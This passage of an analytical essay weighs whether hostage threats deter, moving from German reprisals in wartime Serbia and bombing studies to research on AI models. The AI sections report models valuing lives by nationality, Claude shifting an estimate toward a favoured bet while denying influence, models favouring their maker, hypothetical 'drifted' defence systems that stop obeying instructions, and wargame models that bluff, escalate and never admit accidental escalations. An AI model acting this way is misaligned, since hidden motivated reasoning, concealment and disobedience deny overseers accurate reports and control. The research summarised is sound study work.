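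The Germans achieved some of their aims. By the end of November they had driven the Partisans out of Užice and suppressed the uprising, and Mihailović's restraint then made it easier for them to concentrate on the Partisans. But they had also sent in an infantry division from France and a regiment from Greece, so it is hard to attribute this to the reprisals. German officers soon noticed that the massacres had made the guerrillas treat German prisoners worse. A German who escaped from the guerrillas after Gornji Milanovac had reported that they were treating their prisoners humanely. After the massacres at Kraljevo and Kragujevac, a senior officer reported that the guerrillas usually mistreated and shot prisoners.

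German commanders began to doubt that the shootings were working. The army halved the ratios in February 1943 and abolished them later that year.

### Other reasons to stop

Mihailović would have had good reasons to stop fighting even if he had cared nothing for civilians. German reinforcements were arriving, and his men could not beat them in open battle. He also needed to keep his army intact until the Allies landed so that it could help restore the king. The Partisans had less reason to wait. They were fighting partly for the Soviet Union, which needed help in 1941, and the collapse of the old order could help them carry out a revolution.

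Mihailović's feud with Tito's Partisans may also explain why he stopped attacking Germans. He stopped at about the time he started attacking the Partisans, and he may have seen Tito as the more serious long-term enemy. But he may have attacked the Partisans because he believed their raids were getting Serbs killed.

The order of events counts against the simple explanation that concern for civilians held the Chetniks back. The Germans had been shooting hostages since July, so the Chetniks knew about the reprisals when they joined the uprising in August, and they kept fighting until October. Perhaps they did not believe the Germans would kill on such a scale until it happened. But German reinforcements were building up in the same weeks, so the timing also fits the military explanation.

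The massacres probably influenced him. He gave the deaths of Serbs as a reason, a British officer saw how the aftermath affected him, and the number of lives at stake was enormous. This evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim. It is unclear whether the Partisans cared less about Serb lives. In terms of the basic condition, they may have put the same weight on each life but had more to gain from attacking.

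### When staying out of the fighting is no protection

In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2004) gave a general explanation of why such reprisals drive people to join the enemy. He defined indiscriminate violence as violence against people chosen for belonging to a group, whatever they have done as individuals, and argued that it is counterproductive under quite common conditions.

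*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains why indiscriminate killing can push people to join rebels. If an army kills only people who help the rebels, anyone can reduce the danger by not helping them. If it kills people because of where they live, bystanders run roughly the same risk as participants, and may run a greater one, since an unarmed villager is easier to find and kill than a guerrilla. Joining the rebels then starts to look safer than staying at home, and it also offers revenge.

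Suppose a villager in Serbia thinks he has a 5 percent chance of dying in a reprisal if he stays home, and an 8 percent chance of dying if he joins the Partisans. A small attachment to the cause would be enough to make him join. If the Germans had shot only Partisans and their helpers, his risk at home might have been close to zero, and joining would have taken much more conviction.

Villagers faced the assurance problem again. The chance of harm to a man who complied (p0) had risen almost to the chance if he resisted (p1), which gave him a reason to join the guerrillas and could supply Mihailović's competitor with recruits. The same threat could restrain Mihailović himself, because a commander who added up the deaths across the country had a reason to stop. The Germans set their quotas by counting their dead and wounded soldiers, so every attack he called off saved lives somewhere in Serbia,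 even though nobody could know whose.

Armies use indiscriminate violence anyway because, Kalyvas argues, it takes much less effort than finding out who is guilty. He expects it mostly early in a conflict, when one side is far stronger and information is scarce, and says that most forces eventually become more selective. The German move away from the hundred-to-one rule fits that pattern.

Evidence that reprisals create rebels can be misleading. In 1941 German soldiers destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo, and the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, points out that the number rose because existing bands had split in half when it became too dangerous to gather in large groups. The historian whose figures he uses concluded that German repression had held down partisan violence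 there until the autumn of 1943. Historians also hear from people who joined the rebels after a massacre, and seldom from those who considered it and stayed at home. The accounts of recruitment in Serbia could have the same bias.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall avoided these problems by studying Russia's second war in Chechnya. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian artillery at two bases shelled 73 populated places and did not shell another 74 within range. Most of the shells came from a base that fired at random times on random days, a standard Russian method of making movement dangerous for rebels. Much of the rest came from drunk or careless gunners at the other base. Neither drunkenness nor a random schedule should depend on how rebellious a village is, so the shelled and unshelled villages should have been similar before the shelling.

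Lyall paired each of 159 artillery strikes with an unshelled village similar to the shelled one in population, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and other respects. He then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the unshelled ones. The drop was therefore 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, or 24 percent of their earlier average. He found no sign that the rebels had moved their attacks to villages within about five kilometres.

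Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against the rebels, who brought the danger and cannot protect them from it. Villagers may ask the rebels to stop, organize against them or go over to the government. He expects rebels who want a nationalist, ethnic or ideological bond with the population to be more likely to give way, while groups held together by loot can ignore the complaints. He did not test that prediction, but it fits Mihailović well.

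If the Chechen shelling really was random, villagers could not have stopped it by stopping the rebels, so the result does not prove that hostage threats work. Either people wrongly believed that quiet villages would be spared, or the shelling reduced attacks in some other way, such as by making it harder for rebels to move.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva also doubted that this kind of artillery fire is truly random, and complained that Lyall's analysis lacked a theory. In *Random or Retributive?*, Siroky argues that researchers have blurred the difference between random violence and retaliation for an attack, and have paid too little attention to where and when rebels respond. A drop in attacks in one place over a few months does not mean the violence was effective. Lyall himself warned against drawing conclusions about who wins wars from 90 days of data.

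### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues found the opposite in South Vietnam. American officers had rated more than 10,000 hamlets on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers matched the ratings for July to December 1969 with records of where American aircraft dropped bombs, and counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike landed within two kilometres.

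Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, about 74 percent of those bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed that month. Hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control were also less likely to move towards the government if aircraft had bombed them.

The bombed hamlets might have stayed with the Viet Cong anyway, because pilots bombed places where the Viet Cong were strong. Fully insurgent hamlets received about ten times as many strikes as fully government ones. The researchers tried to account for this in two ways. First, they compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had nearly the same history, size and surroundings. Second, they used each hamlet's control rating in July and August to predict how heavily aircraft would bomb it in September, then tested whether hamlets with heavier predicted bombing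 were more under Viet Cong control in December. The results of both methods suggested that bombing helped the Viet Cong.

The second method is less convincing than it sounds because it assumes that, for hamlets with the same September rating, control in July and August is related to control in December only through the bombing. If the Viet Cong were well established locally in ways the September rating missed, the estimated effect of the bombing would include the effect of that local strength. The researchers also had no good data on what ground troops were doing.

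*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses a better comparison, from the Vietnam War. The Americans used an algorithm to help decide where to bomb, and it rounded its scores, so two places with almost identical scores could fall on either side of a rounding threshold and face different amounts of bombing for no reason connected with the war. This makes it hard to dismiss the paper's finding that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

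### Why the studies disagree

The researchers may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues looked at who controlled each hamlet. Rebels who fully control a place have no need to attack anyone there, so fewer attacks can mean that the rebels are losing or that they have already won. But the difference in measurement cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Dell and Querubin found that bombing also increased military activity.

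Kocher and colleagues suggest that the rebels' organization also matters. Chechen rebels mostly fought in and around their own villages, where their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong answered to a party hierarchy and could draw on outside support, so angry villagers had little influence over them. The Serbian case fits this explanation well. The Chetniks wanted to restore the Serbia they came from, while the Partisans belonged to a disciplined party with loyalties beyond Serbia. But the explanation was fitted after the fact to a handful of wars, and more cases could easily overturn it.

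On this account, indiscriminate violence restrains a force when the victims can influence that force. Residents of a city protected by a drifted air-defence system could not influence it, so the rival would have to rely entirely on the system's own concern for them.

In Vietnam, people could gain some safety by complying, but the terms were harsh because they could not stay at home and keep out of the war. A leaflet dropped from aircraft in some areas urged villagers to leave for government territory and warned that those who stayed "will never be able to know when other bombs will fall."

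### The advantage of caring less

Even a threat with good assurance has a drawback when several armed forces are competing, because it works best on the force that cares most about the threatened civilians. Suppose a raid in Serbia would kill ten German soldiers and raise the chance that the Germans shoot 1,000 civilians by 80 percentage points, which adds 800 expected deaths. Two movements both think the raid is worth 400 lives. A movement that gives each civilian full weight will call it off, because 800 is more than 400, but one that gives each civilian four-tenths of full weight will count the 800 deaths as 320 and go ahead.

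The second movement then gets the captured rifles, the prestige and the recruits. Vučković had foreseen this at Gornji Milanovac, when he joined a risky attack so that the Partisans would not get all the credit. By 1945 the Partisans had about 800,000 fighters and were on their way to governing Yugoslavia. Soviet and British support helped them a lot, so nobody can say how much the German reprisals contributed. But the reprisals did help to sideline the movement that was more willing to leave the Germans alone.

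The same thing would happen if the second movement cared just as much about civilians but thought the raid was worth 1,000 lives. A threat deters the forces that have little to gain compared with how much they care about civilians, and the others keep fighting.

The force that holds back also has a new reason to fight its competitor, because the reprisals will continue as long as someone else keeps killing soldiers. If the Chetniks attacked Užice partly to stop the Partisans from provoking the Germans, then the German threat helped turn one resistance movement against the other, and the Germans would presumably have welcomed a Chetnik victory.

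Suppose a country has two drifted air-defence systems, one that cares about people in cities and one that cares about the task of intercepting. A neighbour threatens a city. The first system stops firing, but the second keeps firing and takes over the airspace that the first has left undefended. The threat has stopped the only system it could influence. If the neighbour then destroys the city because the firing continued, it punishes the system that complied, and that system will have no reason to believe the neighbour's next promise.

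## Measurements of whose lives AI models value

Before threatening a city, a rival would want to know whether the system defending it values the lives of the people there. The Germans in Serbia found out how the two guerrilla movements would respond only after the killing had begun. Anyone with access to an AI model can test it beforehand by asking it the same question thousands of times. Researchers have done this with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some of their questions, the model must choose between saving people from different countries.

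The models tested are civilian products, not systems trained to defend one nation. Experiments on them can show whether training can produce a preference for one nation's people and whether outsiders can detect it, but they can't show what a military system would value.

### From choices to exchange rates

The best-known attempt to measure whose lives AI models value came from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and two American universities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model answered A or B to show which outcome it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the two options in case a model favoured one letter.

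They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x), which is how highly the model ranks it, and a variance σ²(x), which is how much that ranking wobbles from one answer to the next. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a gap of zero into a probability of 0.5 and a large gap into a probability close to 1. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the answers and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

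To compare nationalities, the researchers used outcomes in which N people from a given country survive a terminal illness. These outcomes don't mention the model's own actions, so they test for concern about the people rather than a constraint on what the model does. For each country, the researchers fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a × ln N + b. An *exchange rate* is the number of people from one country whose survival has the same utility as the survival of one person from another.

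Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Invented values of a and b show how the method can produce that figure. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, while b is 1.00 for Japan and −0.15 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person has a utility of 1.00, because ln 1 is 0. Saving N Americans has the same utility when

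0.5 × ln N − 0.15 = 1.00

which gives ln N = 2.3, so N is about 10. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American about 87 percent of the time, and would be evenly split between one Japanese person and ten Americans.

GPT-4o also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although an American company made it. Mazeika and colleagues note that, when asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

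In the basic condition, threatening twice as many people made the threat twice as strong. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100,000 people to a million instead adds only as much utility as going from one person to ten. For a system that really valued lives this way, a threat against a large city would be only slightly stronger than a threat against a small one. But the logarithmic curve describes answers about curing illness and may not apply to missile strikes.

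### Newer models disagree

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its ranking is not typical of newer ones. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) used the released code to rerun the country test on newer models and found that the rates varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly even-handed, valuing Nigerian lives, which it ranked highest, only a third more than French lives, which it ranked lowest. GPT-5 treated all the nationalities almost equally, but the smaller GPT-5 Nano valued a Pakistani life at almost 50 American ones and ranked outcomes with more Chinese deaths above outcomes with fewer.

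The only model in the test to put Americans first was DeepSeek V3.2, which is Chinese, and its preference was slight.

These figures need some care, partly because the blogger's main complaint was political, that models undervalue white people and men. To save money, arctotherium had the models answer without reasoning first. The blogger also measured some models by illnesses cured and others by deaths, so their rates are not strictly comparable. The deaths version produced many unusable answers, which may partly explain GPT-5 Nano's odd result.

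Academic work supports the general finding that models have consistent preferences of this kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models. Those utilities correctly predicted about 93 percent of the choices between lives of different nationalities that were not used in the fitting.

These biases do not look like patriotism. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries on subjective questions, such as which had the more interesting culture. A French, a Chinese and an American model all leaned towards poorer countries, so the developer's nationality did not determine the direction of the bias. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with people from both countries on questionnaires about moral values, and reported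 that US values persist in the Chinese models. A system could share American values without valuing American lives more than others. Still, a state that wanted its system to care especially about its own people probably could not rely on ordinary training.

### How much the question matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on trivial details. The utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put long software-engineering logs in front of the question.

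The order of the options had more effect. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It showed a clear preference when the researchers changed the sum, always taking the money at $10,000 and always taking the car at $1,000. They argue that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities predict better across many models.

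A more damaging criticism came from a reader who reran the experiment online. In the original, the model chooses which of two "observations about the state of the world" it prefers, but isn't told that the people in the other option will die. It could therefore be choosing which news is more welcome. When the reader changed each option to state who would live and who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

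The paper's first author replied that the team had meant to ask about news, and agreed that it should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other. The author also accepted that a model does not have a single utility function, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one-to-one. The critic answered that the paper had presented its results as preferences between lives, when they were preferences between pieces of news. For threats, the critic's argument is stronger, because a rival issuing an ultimatum specifies that particular people will die or be spared. The rate of 1.7 is therefore the more relevant one.

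Trhlik and colleagues varied the task instead of the wording. Models faced the same choices either with no task attached or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same across these five settings, with saving lives above receiving money and money above debt, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed. For a typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when no task was attached.

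A shift of that size could decide whether a threat works. In the air-defence example, the threat could deter the system only if the system gave each life a weight above 0.08. If that weight were 0.15 in one setting and 2.47 times smaller in another, it would be about 0.06 in the second. Facing the same threat, the system would hold its fire in the first setting and shoot in the second.

Averaging a model's answers to a repeated question may also hide how much they vary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's repeated choices mix several rankings. Suppose a system strongly favours its own country's people in six runs out of ten and treats everyone alike in the other four. The average would suggest a moderate attachment, even though the system shows either a strong one or none in each run.

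### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Choosing A over B has no consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 percent of the time. But these questions still measured only what the models said they would choose.

In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and sometimes it had ranked it low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

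The high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no prize. The models were capable of better work, since simply urging them to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons. The researchers conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate anything.

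This result suggests that hostage threats may not work, because a threat, like the prize, is a statement about what someone else will do later. But preferences might affect a choice, such as whether to fire, without affecting how hard a model tries to write well. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, however, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries with no sponsor, so a consequence described in a prompt can change behaviour. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, though, and avoiding them could reflect a rule against taking part in harm as easily as concern for the victims.

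Other experiments find some connection between models' preferences and their actions. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and the models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from choices with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. None of these experiments tested whether a model would give something up to protect one nation's people, but they suggest that a rival should pay more attention to a system's actions than to its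 answers.

### Values that bend the answers

Models' preferences can also affect their answers to unrelated questions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs, the good cause won if the estimate was below that number. An unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

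In one run, the good cause would win only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model's reasoning started at 54 million and moved down through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that the bet was not influencing it. Gemini and the Chinese Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

Pleasing the user probably explains part of this bias. It was among the strongest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

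Betley and colleagues also found that some models favour the company that built them, which may be the closest parallel to national loyalty. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was a competitor. GPT models did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers did not test nationality, and they caution that a model that supports its maker in one setting may not do so in another.

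If military systems behaved similarly, the basic condition would need a correction, because it treats the weight on lives and the estimated chances of a strike as separate. A system motivated to intercept might reason its way to believing that the rival was bluffing, just as Claude reasoned its way down to 36 million giraffe spots. A threat could then fail even against a system that understood it and cared about the city, because the system's other goals had lowered its estimate of the danger.

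### Telling a system whom to protect

A home state might specify whose lives its military AI should value. It is unclear whether any defence ministry or developer has published instructions telling a military system whose interests to protect. Related documents exist for civilian models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which according to Betley and colleagues covers how Claude should relate to the company and pursue moral values. The blogger arctotherium urged the US Department of Defense to test models' exchange rates between lives before adopting them, and guessed that the department would prefer models that value Americans most, perhaps with other nations ranked by alliance.

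Training a model to have such a preference looks feasible. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model, made by Meta, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. They were trying to reduce political bias, but someone could use the same method to make a model favour one nation. Given what Zhou and Ackerman found, the model might not act on that preference.

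A written instruction would be easier still. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician, its choices changed to match. Its choices as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. However, an attachment that depends on an instruction may not last, because a drifted system has already stopped obeying some of its instructions, and the one about whom to protect could be among them.

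### What an outsider could measure

Anyone with access to a model can measure its preferences cheaply. Testing GPT-5 on 11 countries cost arctotherium about $20. Detecting a hidden bias is harder because the model's reasoning may not reveal it, but Betley and colleagues detected one by asking the same question many times and changing only the name of the company. A rival could run the same test with the names of countries.

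A rival would rarely have access to another state's air-defence software, and the software might not answer questions. Trhlik and colleagues collected 122,500 choices from each model to estimate its preferences among 50 outcomes in five settings. A rival watching a border would see only a handful of engagements, all in one setting. Testing a civilian model from the same developer would not help much either, because models from one developer can differ as much as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano do.

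The results from civilian models make it plausible that a military AI would value one nation's people over others. Models rank nationalities in consistent ways that their developers apparently never intended, and fine-tuning can change what they prefer. But a rival would need to know how strong the preference is, and that varies with the question and the task. The home state could measure it far better by testing the system in the conditions it was meant for. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, however, and they would describe the system as it was before it drifted.

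## AI models under threat in simulated nuclear crises

In wargames, two AI models can command rival states and threaten each other turn after turn. This is closer to deterrence than the thousands of times researchers have asked models to rank lives, because those questions involve no opponent who will do harm unless the model gives way. In a nuclear wargame from February 2026, threats usually failed to make the other side back down, though the game's rules probably account for much of that result.

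### A nuclear wargame between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. (Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, is not the Payne who criticized McNamara's way of counting weapons.) Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

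Payne was building on two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne objected that such studies usually relied on single decisions or simplified payoffs, which give nobody time to build a reputation for carrying out threats or failing to.

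In his game, State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, and State Beta had a far larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to a threat until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number, such as 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw the descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps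 up the list. Only the model that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

Option 850 on the list, targeting major cities and demanding surrender, is very nearly a hostage threat. Claude went that far in 64 percent of its games but never launched an all-out attack.

### How often the threats worked

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the figure was 18 percent, though an appendix gives it as 4 of 28, or 14 percent. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" were followed by de-escalation at a similar rate, in 77 of 285 cases (27 percent).

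Even then, the models de-escalated only by using less force. Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 percent of choices).

The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. A rate of 10 percent would mean that nuclear threats helped, while 40 percent would mean that they made things worse.

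The results also mix threats with attacks. Payne describes everything from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use, but that range includes the threat against cities at 850 and a final warning at 950, neither of which kills anyone. He does not report separately how opponents responded to threats against cities. The most quoted result is ambiguous in the same way. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, while the paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. The findings had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

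Some threats failed because opponents didn't believe them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often did less than it had announced, so its opponents learned to ignore its threats. Credible threats didn't always work either. When Claude played itself, both sides rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and a decisive result on turn 7. By the basic condition, a more believable threat should have given each side more reason to refrain. Claude instead escalated first, an option the condition leaves out. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as credible, and that game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game per pairing, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of credibility.

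### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. With a deadline, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six games with deadlines.

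GPT-5.2 was losing a contest over mineral deposits and had one turn left. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In terms of the basic condition, the deadline had raised the gain from acting, g, until it outweighed the danger.

A rival that had watched a drifted system hold its fire for months could wrongly expect more restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened nuclear escalation on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually failed to follow through and predicted another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

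Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different stories from the games without them. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their country's independence and that they had to consider all options. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, although he thinks the pattern is too consistent across scenarios to be a quirk of one.

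All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only one of those was deliberate. Gemini chose it on turn 4 of the game that warned of an enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, having chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that the accident rule was responsible.)

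Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about them, but no model admitted that an escalation was unintended, and opponents took the accidents as signs of aggression. This makes assurance harder. If a drifted system stopped firing and a fault caused one of the rival's missiles to hit the city anyway, the system would probably conclude that complying had not protected the city, and it might not believe an explanation.

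### What the models wrote about civilians

The three models wrote about civilians differently. GPT-5.2 tried to avoid killing them. When it ordered the nuclear strikes on turn 19, it limited them to military targets in the disputed territory and wrote that it was "explicitly avoiding population centers," but the accident rule then changed its choice to an attack on those centres.

Claude treated it as acceptable to threaten cities but not to destroy them. It wrote that a threat against cities "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons."

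In a simulated dispute over mining rights, Gemini threatened to launch everything it had at Alpha's population centres unless Alpha stopped its operations, adding that "we either win together or perish together." Gemini made this threat on turn 15 of a 15-turn game. Each side saw the other's announcements only on the following turn, so GPT-5.2, which played Alpha, could not have read the threat in time to comply.

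GPT-5.2's restraint could reflect a limit on what it would do itself or concern for the people at risk. Either would have produced the same behaviour, because GPT-5.2 was choosing its own targets. To tell them apart, we would need to see a model hold back because the enemy would otherwise kill people, but no model does so in the reasoning Payne quotes. That reasoning includes concerns about territory, credibility, alliances and coups, but the deaths of a model's own citizens never appear as a reason to stop.

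### What the rules rewarded

The models had little reason to mention their citizens. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The recorded state of the game covered territory, military strength, accidents and victory conditions, but not deaths. The leaders' profiles also emphasized other concerns. Alpha's president cared about credibility, avoiding war and keeping allies together, and Beta's premier cared about prestige, ideology and his legacy.

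Under these rules, a model that gave in to a threat lost territory, but the game did not count the people lost with a city. Before its strikes on turn 19, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)."

Threatening a city could win territory by itself. A threat against cities counted at its full value of 850 once either side had crossed the nuclear threshold, and as a milder nuclear threat before that. In Claude's game against itself, one side was nearly four points behind on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened its opponent's cities, while the opponent chose a nuclear threat worth only 350. The gap of 500 decided the game. The opponent had not conceded anything, and it made no difference whether it cared about its cities.

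The failure of these threats is weak evidence about whether threatening real hostages would deter a military AI. A human player might also refuse to give up points to save fictional citizens described in a single sentence. The results do suggest that language models won't reliably put imaginary citizens ahead of an explicit score. That would matter if a military developer trained a system to maximize interceptions or territory held and assumed it would also protect the population.

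Developers have since replaced all three models, and Payne says 21 games are too few to be statistically confident in every finding.

### Language models as nuclear advisers

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He added that militaries already use such models to support decisions and inform human strategists. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested models in that advisory role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

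The 151 scenarios cover crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the countries involved and adding extra sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the enemy has destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes.

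The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their crisis responses. The lowest share was for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and the highest was for GLM, made by Zhipu AI, also a Chinese company. Nearly all the nuclear options the models chose were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its responses, and Claude never did.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, since Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. A military developer could make its system more predictable. But if a drifted system varied this much, a threat that stopped it once could fail the next time, even if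 the rival acted the same way.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of responses for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies, which the models learned about in training, rather than bias. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. To predict how a system would react to a threat, a rival would therefore have to consider the home state's nuclear doctrine as well as how much weight the system gives to protecting that state's people.

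### Two sentences that cannot be separated

The benchmark comes closest to a hostage threat in two extra sentences, one about danger to the nation's survival and one presenting a nuclear strike, either strategic or smaller and tactical, as a possible response. With the strategic version, nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. With the tactical version, only DeepSeek showed a clear rise, of 5.4 points. Neither version clearly lowered the rate for any model.

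Jensen and colleagues always added the sentence about survival together with the one saying that some decision makers favour a nuclear strike, so either could have caused the increase in aggression. The more obvious explanation is that a model becomes more aggressive when its country is in danger. That would be a serious problem for a rival, because threatening the protected people could provoke the very act the threat was meant to prevent. But the model may instead be going along with the decision makers who favour a strike. Comparing the strategic version with the tactical one can't separate these explanations, because both include the sentence about survival.

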